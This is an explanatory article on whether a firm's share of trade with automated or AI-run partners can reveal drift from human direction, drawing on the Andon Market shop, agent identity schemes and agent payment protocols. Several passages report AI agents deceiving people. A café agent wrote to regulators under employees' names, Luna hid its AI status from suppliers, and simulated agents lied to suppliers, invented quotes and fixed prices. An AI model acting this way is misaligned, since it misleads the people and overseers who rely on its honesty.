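# Measuring how much a firm trades with AI-run counterparties, and whether that shows drift from human direction

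## What it means for a firm or its trading partner to be run by AI

A counterparty is the other side of a transaction. A bakery's counterparties include the mill that sells it flour and the café that buys its bread. For most of commercial history, a person on each side agreed to each deal. Software now does a growing part of that work. Programs reorder stock and bid for advertising space, and AI agents (software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as purchases, towards a goal) have begun to buy, sell and, in a few cases, manage shops. People who worry that firms may slip from human control as this continues may want a way to detect it from outside. One possible measure is the counterparty share, the fraction of a firm's transactions, by count or by value, that it makes with automated partners.

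The measure is appealing because outsiders can observe a firm's trade more easily than its internal decisions. A lender, a researcher or a regulator without grounds for a search cannot sit in on a firm's meetings or read the log of who approved which order, but every deal has a second party who also keeps records, and often a bank or payment network that does too. Outsiders can therefore look at whom the firm trades with and try to infer who is directing it.

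Human direction means people's actual ability to set, check and change what a firm does. Legal authority is easy to confirm but may not provide that ability. A board may have the right to reverse any purchase, but it can't effectively use that right if the firm makes forty thousand purchases a day and directors have no summary they can follow. An owner who has handed all buying to a program, but who reads its log every week and could replace it within days, has given up very little control. People can also lose one of these abilities while keeping another. For example, owners may still set a budget long after they have lost track of what the money buys.

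Drift is a firm's gradual movement away from human direction, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a manager stops reviewing orders under $500 because every one she reviewed was fine. A year later the limit is $5,000. The two employees who knew the suppliers by name leave, and nobody replaces them. Each step was sensible, but by the end no one at the firm could take the ordering back from the AI. Because this change has no single date, an outsider would want an indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for something hidden.

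Two rates determine how good an indicator is: how often it fires when the hidden thing is present, and how often it fires when the thing is absent. The ratio between them is what moves a reasonable person's belief:

odds of drift after the alarm = odds of drift before × (rate of alarms among drifting firms ÷ rate of alarms among the rest)

Some invented numbers show why it matters how often healthy firms are flagged. Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms are drifting, and an alarm goes off when a firm's share of trade with automated partners passes some threshold. If it flags 16 of the 20 drifting firms and 10% of the other 980, an outsider gets a useful shortlist of 114 firms, about one in seven of which are drifting. But if ordinary, well-supervised automation puts 60% of the healthy firms over the threshold, the alarm flags 604 firms. Of these, 2.6% are drifting, against 2% of all firms, so the outsider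 learns almost nothing. The share's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what counts as an automated partner, and the candidate definitions differ a good deal.

### A ladder of counterparties

The table orders them by how much people leave open for software to settle.

| Counterparty | Who decides | Who can stop the deal | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that reorders stock | A person, in advance, who chose the supplier, the quantity and the stock level that triggers an order | Anyone who can edit or switch off the script; the supplier, by declining | The firm that runs the script, much as if a clerk had sent the order |
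| An algorithm that sets prices | People choose the objective and the limits; the algorithm computes a price that no one picked | Staff, by capping or freezing prices, often after some sales have gone through | The seller, though courts may release it from an obvious pricing error |
| An agent buying what a person asked for | The person picks the item and perhaps a top price; the agent picks the seller and handles the checkout | The person, if the agent asks before paying; otherwise only by cancelling or returning | The person, for what they authorised; the cost of a wrong purchase is less settled |
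| An agent choosing what to buy within a budget | The agent; a person supplies the money and the purpose | Whoever controls the card or account, usually without advance notice of any one purchase | The person or firm that funded the agent |
| A firm managed by AI | AI systems pick products, prices, suppliers and staff; people pick the goal and whether the firm carries on | The owners, by overruling the agent or withdrawing the money, if they are watching | The company or person behind the firm, since the law does not treat an AI system as a party |

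The liability column barely changes from top to bottom. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The law binds whoever is behind the program to the deal. This is convenient for commerce but doesn't help outsiders, because a valid invoice from a company with a registered address looks the same whichever row of the table the company falls in. The column on stopping the deal does change. Near the top of the table, a person can usually intervene before the goods move, while further down the owner can mostly just prevent the next deal.

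For counting purposes, a counterparty is automated when software of any kind commits it to a deal without a person approving that deal. A firm whose reorder script drafts orders for an employee to release each morning is not an automated counterparty. If the firm removes the release step, it becomes one, and the supplier may never notice.

Older forms of automated trade are a good test of the ladder because they are familiar and nobody thinks the firms that use them are out of control. In electronic data interchange, used since the 1970s, companies' computers exchange business documents in a fixed format. When a supermarket's stock of tinned tomatoes falls below a set number, its system sends the wholesaler a purchase order. The wholesaler's system checks stock, price and credit, returns an acknowledgement, and passes the order to the warehouse. An invoice follows in the same way. Nobody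 at either firm reads anything on a routine order. Both firms are automated counterparties and belong on the lowest step of the ladder. A wholesaler with a few large customers could make nearly all its sales this way, and its counterparty share would be close to 100%. Its sales staff would still negotiate the price list with the supermarket's buyers once a year, and either side could phone the other. A firm's counterparty share can therefore be near the maximum while people still fully direct the firm.

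Automated advertising auctions are harder to place on the ladder. As a web page loads, the site offers its empty advertising slot to an exchange, which sends a description of the slot and the visitor to bidding programs. Each program computes a bid for its advertiser, and the winner's advertisement appears, all within about a tenth of a second. An algorithm sets the price of the bid, but selecting this slot over thousands of others looks more like an agent spending within a budget, even though the software may contain nothing that anyone would call an agent. It seems best to place such a buyer by the widest discretion it has, which puts it on the budget step. The advertiser's staff choose the budget, the audience and a target cost, and learn from a later report what they bought. A firm that buys ten million slots at a fraction of a cent each, and also rents an office and pays a law firm,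 makes almost all its transactions with automated counterparties by count, but perhaps only a small share by value.

Suppose a consumer asks a shopping agent for running shoes under $120, and the agent searches, compares and fills a basket. If the agent shows the basket and waits for approval, the shop has sold to a person who used software to shop. If the person signed a mandate last week (a record of what they authorised the agent to buy) and the agent pays without asking again when the price drops, the shop has dealt with an automated counterparty. The software, the shop and the shoes can be identical in both cases. An agent credential, a cryptographic proof that a request comes from a particular registered agent, would show the shop that software made the request, but not whether a person approved the purchase. The payment may also leave a trace, through a card token issued for an agent's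 use or through x402, a protocol by which software pays for a web request with a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency) and leaves a record on a public blockchain.

People manage the wholesaler, the advertiser and the household in these examples. There are few real cases of the last step of the ladder, and most of what the public knows about it comes from one shop in San Francisco.

### Andon Market

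Andon Labs is a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. Its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, lists a team of eight and the slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In April 2026 the company opened a boutique on Union Street, in the Cow Hollow district, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to set up a shop and run it profitably, and gave it a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and internet access.

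Luna chose the name, brand, stock, prices and opening hours. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, which draws on the company's launch post, it commissioned a muralist. It also found painters on Yelp, sent them an enquiry, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished. It advertised for staff, interviewed them by phone and picked two. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* lists inventory, pricing, hours and supplier contracts as its responsibilities, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares its position to a chief executive's. The results were mixed. Besides ordering too many candles, Luna neglected to schedule anyone for the opening weekend and had to find a worker at the last minute, according to SFist, which also reported the founders' part in the project.

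Humans played a considerable part in Luna's shop. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed the three-year lease and helped with permits, which Petersson said Luna sometimes struggled with. Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works in the shop, guarantees their pay, and has said it will step in when needed. Observer put the rent at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the lease, nearly three times the total Luna received. It also reported Luna's own estimate that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000. With those losses, the shop stays open because the two founders have decided to keep paying for it, and they could decide to stop.

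Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting from a conference in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson on businesses with zero human "decision-makers". According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from two weeks after the opening, Luna had that week ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed consignment deals with artists (the shop displays a work and pays the artist if it sells) and changed the staff rota, all without prior human approval. Luna took broken tools and strategic doubts to what the post calls the Board. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited in September and wrote that Luna still needs people to "rubber stamp" any decision. It also quotes a clerk who told *IEEE Spectrum* that he feels almost as if he runs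 the store himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

None of these sources is ideal. A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence of it, particularly in a post written to answer sceptics. Andon Labs has an interest in the more dramatic version. The SFGate line is a verdict at the end of an unflattering review, and the excerpt gives no example of an approval. Still, the accounts are compatible if we distinguish routine decisions from legal ones. In nearly every report, choices about ordering, pricing and scheduling start with Luna. People act on matters with legal weight. Andon Market is therefore an AI-run firm, meaning one whose routine management decisions come from AI systems, whoever owns it or is legally responsible for it.

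The dismissal of August 2026 illustrates this division. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to termination. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued informal warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual step, apparently because the handbook was no longer in its working memory. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds, from the company's post, that the worker bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission, and that on another occasion Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker proposed leaving the shop unattended.

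Andon Labs intervened by asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports, to think about whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal. According to Stan, lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna advised leaving the conversation to a human. In Barmann's version, Luna handled more of the procedure, including telling the rest of the staff. In every version, people noticed the problem, raised it and made the final decision, so headlines about an AI that fired a human overstate what Luna did. The company conceded much of this, writing that it had to remind Luna to act.

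So Andon Market is AI-run and, judging by the dismissal, under human direction. The founders set its goal, check what it does, and change its course when they dislike it. Any measurement that treats AI operation as proof that human direction is absent starts with a mistake. But this supervision takes a lot of work, and it comes from a lab whose business is studying agents and which is watching two storefronts. In its launch post, the lab promised to monitor "every interaction" but warned that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop" as such firms spread. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, banking and a browser. A Pion customer may watch their business far less closely than the founders watch theirs, yet both firms would be called "AI-run".

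### Who trades with an AI-run shop

On its website, Andon Market names some of its suppliers: P.F. Candle Co. of Los Angeles, the pen maker LAMY, Brightland for olive oil, Sightglass for the free coffee, and a San Francisco ceramicist, Dan Salazar. Local artists also supply work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how one of them, Melissa Ayr, filled out forms and negotiated with Luna over which pieces the shop would show and on what terms. The workers are people on Andon Labs' payroll. The customers are passers-by and curious visitors, who pick up a telephone receiver and tell Luna what they want to buy. Many try to haggle, though one visitor Axios met could not get a lower price on a $75 hoodie. Sources reports that the checkout does not technically need Luna, but that Andon Labs wants people to have the experience of buying from an AI.

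None of these counterparties has been reported to be an AI-run firm, so the most thoroughly AI-managed shop on public record probably has a share of AI-run counterparties at or near zero. Its share of automated counterparties is a separate figure, which nobody has published. If Luna orders pens through a wholesale site whose software accepts the order without a clerk, the purchase counts as automated, even though people run the pen company. If Dan Salazar sells ten batches of pots a year and one goes to Andon Market, a tenth of his sales by count are to an AI-run firm, but that wouldn't suggest his pottery is escaping human direction.

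A supplier might not even know that it is dealing with an AI. Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* reports that Luna did not at first tell suppliers it was an AI, and sometimes told job candidates only when they asked. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona negotiated supplier contracts, missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times, and wrote to city regulators under the names of two employees. Anyone sorting the café's correspondence into human and machine would have wrongly counted those letters as human. Mona has also had a video meeting with another AI agent that was seeking to learn about running a business, but no report mentions a sale between them. Press reports can also disagree about which model runs an agent. In the week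 of the dismissal, Stan named Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star named it as Claude Opus 4.8, perhaps because the lab had changed it in between.

### Counting "automated" and "AI-run" separately

A deal is automated on one side if no person on that side approved it, whereas a firm is AI-run if its routine decisions come from AI. The deals made by the wholesaler's computer are automated, but the wholesaler is not AI-run. An AI-managed shop whose owner signs off every order is AI-run, but its orders are not automated. The narrow sense of "AI-run counterparty" worth tracking is an AI-run firm that software commits to the deal. Andon Market's suppliers have such a counterparty if the post in Luna's name is right, but not if the SFGate reporter is right about the rubber stamp. A count that leaves out the approval step cannot show which account is correct.

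Counting orders from AI-run firms together with other automated orders would also hide the kind people are worried about. Suppose a wholesaler handles 10,000 orders a month, 9,900 of which arrive by electronic data interchange or some other automatic route, and 30 of those come from AI-run firms. Its automated share is 99%. If orders from AI-run firms grow tenfold and displace other automatic orders, the AI-run share rises from 0.3% to 3%, but the automated share stays at 99%, so an outsider with only the combined figure would see no change.

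An AI-run firm may also bluff its trading partners, which a reorder script cannot do. Andon Labs runs a simulated vending-machine business to test models. Petersson told Sources that in this simulation, Claude models had lied to suppliers, invented competitors' quotes and coordinated prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was "basically clean". This is one company's account of its own simulation, and the differences between models suggest that such conduct depends on the particular system, not on AI management as such. But trade with a counterparty that can do these things bears more directly on the larger worry about decoupling, a state in which a group of firms keeps producing and growing without depending on what people want or decide. Automatic orders for tinned tomatoes bear on it less, however many there are, because they begin with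 shoppers who want tomatoes.

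## What an agent's digital identity proves

A supplier who receives an order from software usually can't tell who decided to place it, but can sometimes check where it came from. Payment networks, internet companies and blockchain developers have begun to give AI agents digital identities to make this check possible. Such an identity might support any of four claims, which people often confuse. Suppose a café's buying agent orders flour through a mill's website.

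- Identity: the order comes from agent X, and not from something pretending to be agent X.
- Authority: agent X may act for the café.
- Entity: the café is a known legal entity, such as a registered company that the mill could sue.
- Autonomy: agent X placed the order without a person approving it.

The claims about an agent's identity, authority, entity and autonomy are independent. A genuine agent can exceed its authority, and an agent with full authority can work for a person who has no company. The first three claims matter to a mill that fears fraud or an unpaid bill, the risks that the designers of these schemes mostly had in mind. Someone counting automated counterparties needs the autonomy claim, which none of the leading schemes certifies.

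### Signed web requests

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name a program gives for itself and by its network address. Anyone can fake the name, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the internet's technical rules, uses cryptographic signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a procedure that would run as follows at the mill:

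1. The company that provides the agent generates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts the mill's site, it uses the private key to sign parts of its request. It must sign at least the name of the mill's site and the web address of the key file, and it adds a creation time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
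3. The mill's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy.
4. The server checks that the signature fits the public key and has not expired. Only a holder of the private key could have produced a signature that fits.

The mill can then log, limit or block requests under that web address. This supports a narrow form of the identity claim. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that a holder of a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and open another. The signature doesn't have to cover the contents of the order, either. If the agent signs only the site's name and the key address, anyone who copies the signature can attach it to a different order to the same site until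 it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

The signing key belongs to the agent's provider, so a thousand cafés using one company's buying agent could all reach the mill under the same address. The draft also advises against tying keys to individual people, to protect privacy. An outsider who counted distinct signers would therefore learn how many providers' agents dealt with the mill, not how many customers it had.

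Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa vouches for the agent. Developers register their agents with Visa, which lists the public keys in its own directory. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant's main task is to check a signature from a "Visa-approved" agent. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare, explains how Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many shops, runs the check. Cloudflare confirms that the signature is there, looks up the key, and checks the time limits. It also checks that it has not recently seen the same one-time number, which stops a thief from replaying a copied request. It then reads a tag that marks the agent as either browsing or paying, rebuilds the text that the agent signed, and verifies the signature against it. Mastercard's Agent Pay works on the same base.

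Visa's protocol also partly supports the authority claim. An approved agent can send data showing whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant, and can present a payment credential. *From bot to buyer* (Forestell, 2025) lists three questions the protocol answers for a merchant: whether the agent is authorised to engage, which consumer is behind it, and whether it can complete the transaction. None of them concerns how the consumer took part in the purchase. The shopping agent that buys running shoes would arrive with the same tag for paying whether or not the person had approved the basket, and none of Cloudflare's checks would distinguish the two cases.

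### ERC-8004

Signed requests require someone to publish a key on a website or get Visa's approval. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, lets anyone register an agent without permission. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A person or program with a crypto wallet calls the registry, which creates a numbered token and assigns it to that wallet. The owner can link the token to a registration file, immediately or later. The file gives the agent's name, a description, the services it offers and where to reach them, and whether it takes x402 payments. The owner can also name a separate wallet to receive payments, and that wallet must sign to prove consent.

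A second registry holds the agent's reputation. Any wallet except those of the agent's owner and operators can post feedback, which consists of a number and up to two tags such as "uptime". The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but none had gone into service on the main networks by mid-May.

A token of this kind shows which wallet registered it and which wallet owns it now. The owner can transfer it like any other collectible token. The owner never has to give a legal name, and no AI agent has to exist. The extent to which the registry reflects real agents therefore has to be measured, and several groups studied it in 2026.

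Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback event on the blockchains Ethereum, Base, and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) from launch to 13 May 2026, then tried to retrieve the file each pointer referenced.

| | BSC | Base | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 90,145 | 50,985 | 32,343 |
| Owner never set a pointer | 9% | 37% | 53% |
| Valid registration file | 83.3% | 26.9% | 29.3% |
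| Valid file that declares at least one service | 4% | 15% | 3% |
| Registered in batches | under 0.1% | 7.8% | 48.3% |

Of about 173,000 registrations, only some 12,000, or 7%, had a valid file and declared a service of any kind, and a declared service may have no users. A valid file means little by itself. BSC has by far the highest share of valid files but one of the lowest shares with a service. Most BSC owners put the whole file inside the pointer, which makes it easy to pass a format check, and 91% of the BSC agents with a usable description advertise trading. Copying seems to be common on all three chains. The 98,702 agents with usable descriptions had only 14,530 distinct texts among them, and the 50 most common texts covered 77% of the agents.

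Batch registration creates several tokens in one transaction. On Ethereum, 446 of 17,182 transactions produced nearly half of all registrations, with up to 182 tokens in a single transaction. The top 1% of wallets there own 58.5% of registered agents. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since some platforms register agents that other people may run. On Base, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. The wallet behind a registration can therefore belong to neither the agent's operator nor the firm it works for.

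The earliest registrations look even emptier. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000, which owners created from 394 wallets within 7.7 hours on launch day. When Liu read the registry about ten weeks later, 2,144 had a pointer, and only 72 of those pointers led to a readable file. Launch-day rushes are common in crypto, where early holders of a token sometimes hope for a reward, so later registrations are probably of higher quality.

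A later count shows growth, but not on every network. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities on 26 networks on 3 August 2026, including 238,206 on BSC. Its counts of 40,591 on Base and 29,172 on Ethereum are lower than those Xiong and colleagues found in May. Feedback on BSC also appears to drop, from 29,444 records to 11,705, although the registry never deletes feedback, even when its writer withdraws it. The likely reason is that Jin and colleagues took totals from a public interface, while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain events directly. Changes between the two studies therefore can't be read as a trend, and an analyst using the registry to identify agents' payments has to decide which list to trust.

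The reputation scores are weaker evidence than the registrations. A reader who takes the plain average of an agent's feedback can be misled by one entry, because the registry sets almost no limit on the number a reviewer may post. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target t by posting the single value

(n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. They put the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains.

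A good score doesn't prove that an agent has had a real customer. The standard's designers warned against unfiltered averages and expected users to choose which reviewers to trust, but nobody has yet built a dependable way to choose them. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as apparently coordinated accounts. Without those reviewers' feedback, 78% of rated agents on BSC, 87% on Base and 16% on Ethereum have no ratings left.

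### Tying an agent to a legal entity

A web address or a crypto wallet is not a company. The financial system already identifies companies with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), which regulators adopted to track who is on each side of a trade. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, reports that more than 3.4 million entities hold one. Kech heads the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which runs the system. He argues that an agent needs proof of the organisation it acts for, its authority, and the limits of that authority. In his example, a hardware key can prove that an agent is running on a certain device, but not that it represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam.

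The foundation's answer is the verifiable LEI, or vLEI, a digitally signed version of the identifier. Organisations approved by the foundation issue one to a company, and the company's officers can then hold credentials that state their roles. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation (GLEIF), also proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which an officer would issue to an agent. In the paper's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to move money between currencies up to a set limit and for a set period. The agent sends its payment instruction with the whole chain of credentials. Before making the payment, the provider traces the chain from the agent to the officer to the company, confirms that nobody has revoked the authority, and checks that the amount is within the limit.

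This design would support the identity, authority and entity claims together, which neither signed web requests nor ERC-8004 can do. But it is still a proposal. GLEIF has not defined the credential's fields, and payment providers have no standard way to receive it. By contrast, Visa's protocol has handled live purchases since December 2025. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) describes one attempt to use vLEIs for agents, a hackathon prototype called Agent-Anchor that lets a customer check during a call or chat whether an agent belongs to the company it names. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), one company's independent submission, drafts a similar chain for a new agent communication protocol.

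| Scheme | Identity | Authority | Entity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, as a web address | No | No | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, for agents Visa has approved | In part, through data about the shopper | Not for the buyer | No |
| ERC-8004 | Only as a token that a wallet owns | No | No | No |
| vLEI with the proposed agent credential | Yes | Yes, with limits and an end date | Yes | No |

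The vLEI chain is the strongest of these, and it shows most clearly why the autonomy column is empty. The chain always passes through a named person. GLEIF observes that an officer who authorises an agent in advance can keep a human in the chain of accountability even though no human is present when the agent pays. That may satisfy a court, but the chain looks the same whether the officer reads every payment or has ignored the agent for months. If Andon Labs gave Luna such a credential, Luna's candle orders would lead back to one of the founders, whether that founder had approved each order or learned of them only on delivery.

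A more basic difficulty is that a signature is evidence of an action, while the autonomy claim is that no person reviewed the deal. A manager may have read the order on another screen and approved it aloud, leaving no signature. The claim that a person approved a deal is easier to support, because they can sign the approval with their own phone or sign a mandate in advance. Even then, an owner might let software hold the approving key.

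Technical progress could narrow the gap a little. GLEIF lists it as an open problem to prove that the agent running when a payment is made has the configuration its owner authorised. Such a proof might let a checker establish that the software had no built-in approval step, but it would still not show approvals given outside the software.

### What an outsider can infer

A valid signature on an order is good evidence that software sent it. It is weaker evidence that the software is an AI agent, since Web Bot Auth is also meant for search crawlers and automated testing tools, and a fixed reorder script could sign its requests too. With a vLEI chain, an outsider could also group orders by company, which would avoid counting one firm as many trading partners when it may be using many short-lived agents. But LEI records cover a company's identity and ownership, so they can't show whether the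 company is AI-run.

A missing signature is weaker evidence than a signature. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests are unsigned, and that a site can't tell from an unsigned request whether a person or a program sent it. This holds while few agents sign. If nearly all honest agents signed, an unsigned order would more likely come from a person or from an agent posing as one. The agents posing as people would matter most to someone worried about drift, and they have the least reason to sign. No credential scheme would have caught the letters that Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, sent under employees' names.

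Counting credentials can greatly misstate how much a firm trades with automated counterparties. In a hypothetical month, a shop receives 1,000 orders, and 100 carry a valid agent signature. People approved 40 of those before the agent paid. Among the 900 unsigned orders, software placed 200 without a person's approval. The shop therefore made 260 sales, or 26%, to counterparties acting without approval, but counting signatures gives 10%. The signature count is not a reliable lower bound either, because it includes orders that a person approved.

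Suppose the shop starts to block unrecognised bots and admit registered agents, a setting that Lohe and Allen say Cloudflare plans to offer. The operators behind the 200 unsigned orders register so that they can keep buying. The share of orders with signatures triples to 30%, but the true share stays at 26% because nobody has handed any further decisions to a machine.

An outside researcher who wanted to see signed web requests or vLEI chains would also need a company that receives them to share its logs. A signed request reaches only the shop and any company that filters its traffic, and a vLEI chain would go to the payment provider. Anyone can read ERC-8004 entries, but most have no working agent behind them.

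## What agent payments leave on record, and who can read it

An unsigned order may not show who placed it, but someone still has to pay for the flour, and companies that move money keep records for refunds and disputes. A researcher who can't pick out the software's orders from the mill's web traffic might therefore have better luck with the payment records. How useful those records are depends on the payment method, because the companies involved and the facts they store differ from one method to another.

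### Small payments on a blockchain

Suppose the café's buying agent wants today's wheat price before it orders, and a data provider charges half a cent for it. A fixed card fee would cost far more than that, and two protocols for payments of this size have appeared since 2025. Under x402, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent asks the provider's server for the price.
2. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and an amount. Engineers set this code aside in 1997, according to Visa, in a summary of research it funded with the data firm Artemis, but card fees made such small payments uneconomic.
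3. The agent signs an authorisation to move half a cent in stablecoins from its wallet to the provider's.
4. A facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain.
5. The blockchain records the transfer, and the agent gets its wheat price.

The public record is a token transfer that shows two wallet addresses, an amount, a time and the facilitator's address. The request and the reply passed directly between the agent and the server, so the blockchain doesn't show what the buyer got. It doesn't show the café's name either. An ERC-8004 registration might connect the wallet to a named agent, if the owner filled it in honestly. The same person may own both wallets.

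Dune, a blockchain data company, collects these transfers in a publicly searchable table. It identifies x402 payments by the addresses of known facilitators and by typical transfer patterns. A payment through a facilitator that Dune has not yet listed can look like an ordinary stablecoin transfer. Dune presents the table as a record of machines paying each other without human involvement, and labels every row as business-to-business with high confidence. But it bases these labels on the protocol and does not check each payer. If a student's research program pays two cents for a newspaper article, the table counts the payment as trade between businesses, whether or not the student approved it.

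Stripe, a payments company, and Tempo, a blockchain, built the second protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). It offers two ways to pay on Tempo. A "charge" records each payment on the blockchain, much as x402 does. In a "session", the buyer locks up a sum on the blockchain, a meter elsewhere tracks use, and the parties settle later. If the café's agent looks up 2,000 prices in a day at a tenth of a cent each, charges would leave 2,000 public records, while a session could leave a single settlement of $2. Nobody can tell from that settlement how many purchases it covers, so a counterparty share by count would depend on how the agent paid, though a share by value would not. MPP can also settle in ordinary money, and those payments never reach a blockchain.

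### Card payments by registered agents

In an ordinary online card payment, the shop's payment processor sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. The agent schemes use the same route but replace the card number with a token that the network can trace to a registered agent.

*Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), written by Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes the company's version, Agent Pay. Mastercard registers and verifies the agent, which signs its web requests to the shop and then enters the token in the normal card fields. The shop doesn't have to change its website, but if it doesn't, it learns little more than that an approved agent placed the order and paid. Shops that do the extra work can receive data on what the customer wanted, including the basket, the spending limit, how long the permission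 lasts, and whether the purchase was agent-assisted or autonomous.

The "agent-assisted or autonomous" field comes close to the autonomy claim that the credential schemes leave out. But the buyer's side supplies it, and the shop can't see whether a person was present.

Visa's equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce, also uses agent tokens, which issuers and shops are still learning to handle. Visa (2026) announced in November that more than 140 payment companies, merchants and others had joined over 175 issuers in a programme that tests how to recognise, authenticate and process purchases by agents.

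For each purchase, the issuer knows the cardholder, the shop and the amount, and it can learn that an agent was involved if the network passes that on. It usually doesn't learn what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* notes that merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange the customer's instructions or check whether a purchase matches them.

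American Express, which is both a card issuer and a payment network, published a framework called Intent Intelligence in October 2026. Before the agent buys anything, the customer approves an instruction, which might specify a shop and a maximum budget. The system then creates an identifier and a token for the instruction, and the agent exchanges the token for a payment credential limited by the instruction. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the main change is that the issuer sees the instruction before the purchase. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework had no live integrations when it came out. It also reports that American Express has made a related promise to cover customers for agents' mistakes, but that the promise may not apply to subjective instructions,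 such as those asking for the "best" or something "really nice". This is a difficulty for measuring autonomy, because the vaguest instructions leave the agent the most to decide.

All of these records also depend on the agent using a registered token. If Luna's company card was an ordinary one, the issuer saw only a small business buying candles, as it would have if a founder had typed in the card number.

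### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) keeps a fuller record of who agreed to what. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. AP2 splits each mandate into a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

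Take the shopper who authorises an agent in advance to buy running shoes once the price falls below $120. AP2's *Flow Examples* set out how such a purchase would work:

1. The agent drafts an "open" version of both mandates, with conditions such as the shoe, the price limit and the cards it may use.
2. A "trusted surface" shows them to the shopper, who approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. This screen has to run on conventional code, without a language model. It signs the mandates, which name the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
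3. When the price drops, the agent fills a basket and the shop sends back a signed checkout.
4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that exact checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to a credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the shopper's card. The provider checks them against the limits and returns a payment token. It may also share them with the card network.
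6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop, which checks the basket against the shopper's conditions. The shop's processor checks the payment side.
7. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

If the shopper is present, they see and approve the final basket, so their signature replaces the agent's in step 4. The key on the closed mandate therefore shows whether a person approved the deal or software settled it, which makes it the clearest marker of autonomy in any of these payment records.

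AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key in place of the shopper's, and then the signature is only the provider's word that someone approved. A signature also doesn't show whether the person read the basket before approving it.

The two-part design protects privacy but splits the evidence between the shop, which gets the basket, and the payment companies, which get the amount and a fingerprint of the checkout. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how the parties can put the two halves together in a dispute, but it leaves out of scope how long anyone must keep them and how an investigator would retrieve them. Issuers may also see less than originally planned. The first version of AP2 required that the network and issuer always learn whether an agent was involved and whether a person was present, while AP2's current overview says that the payment message "may" carry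 signals of an agent's presence.

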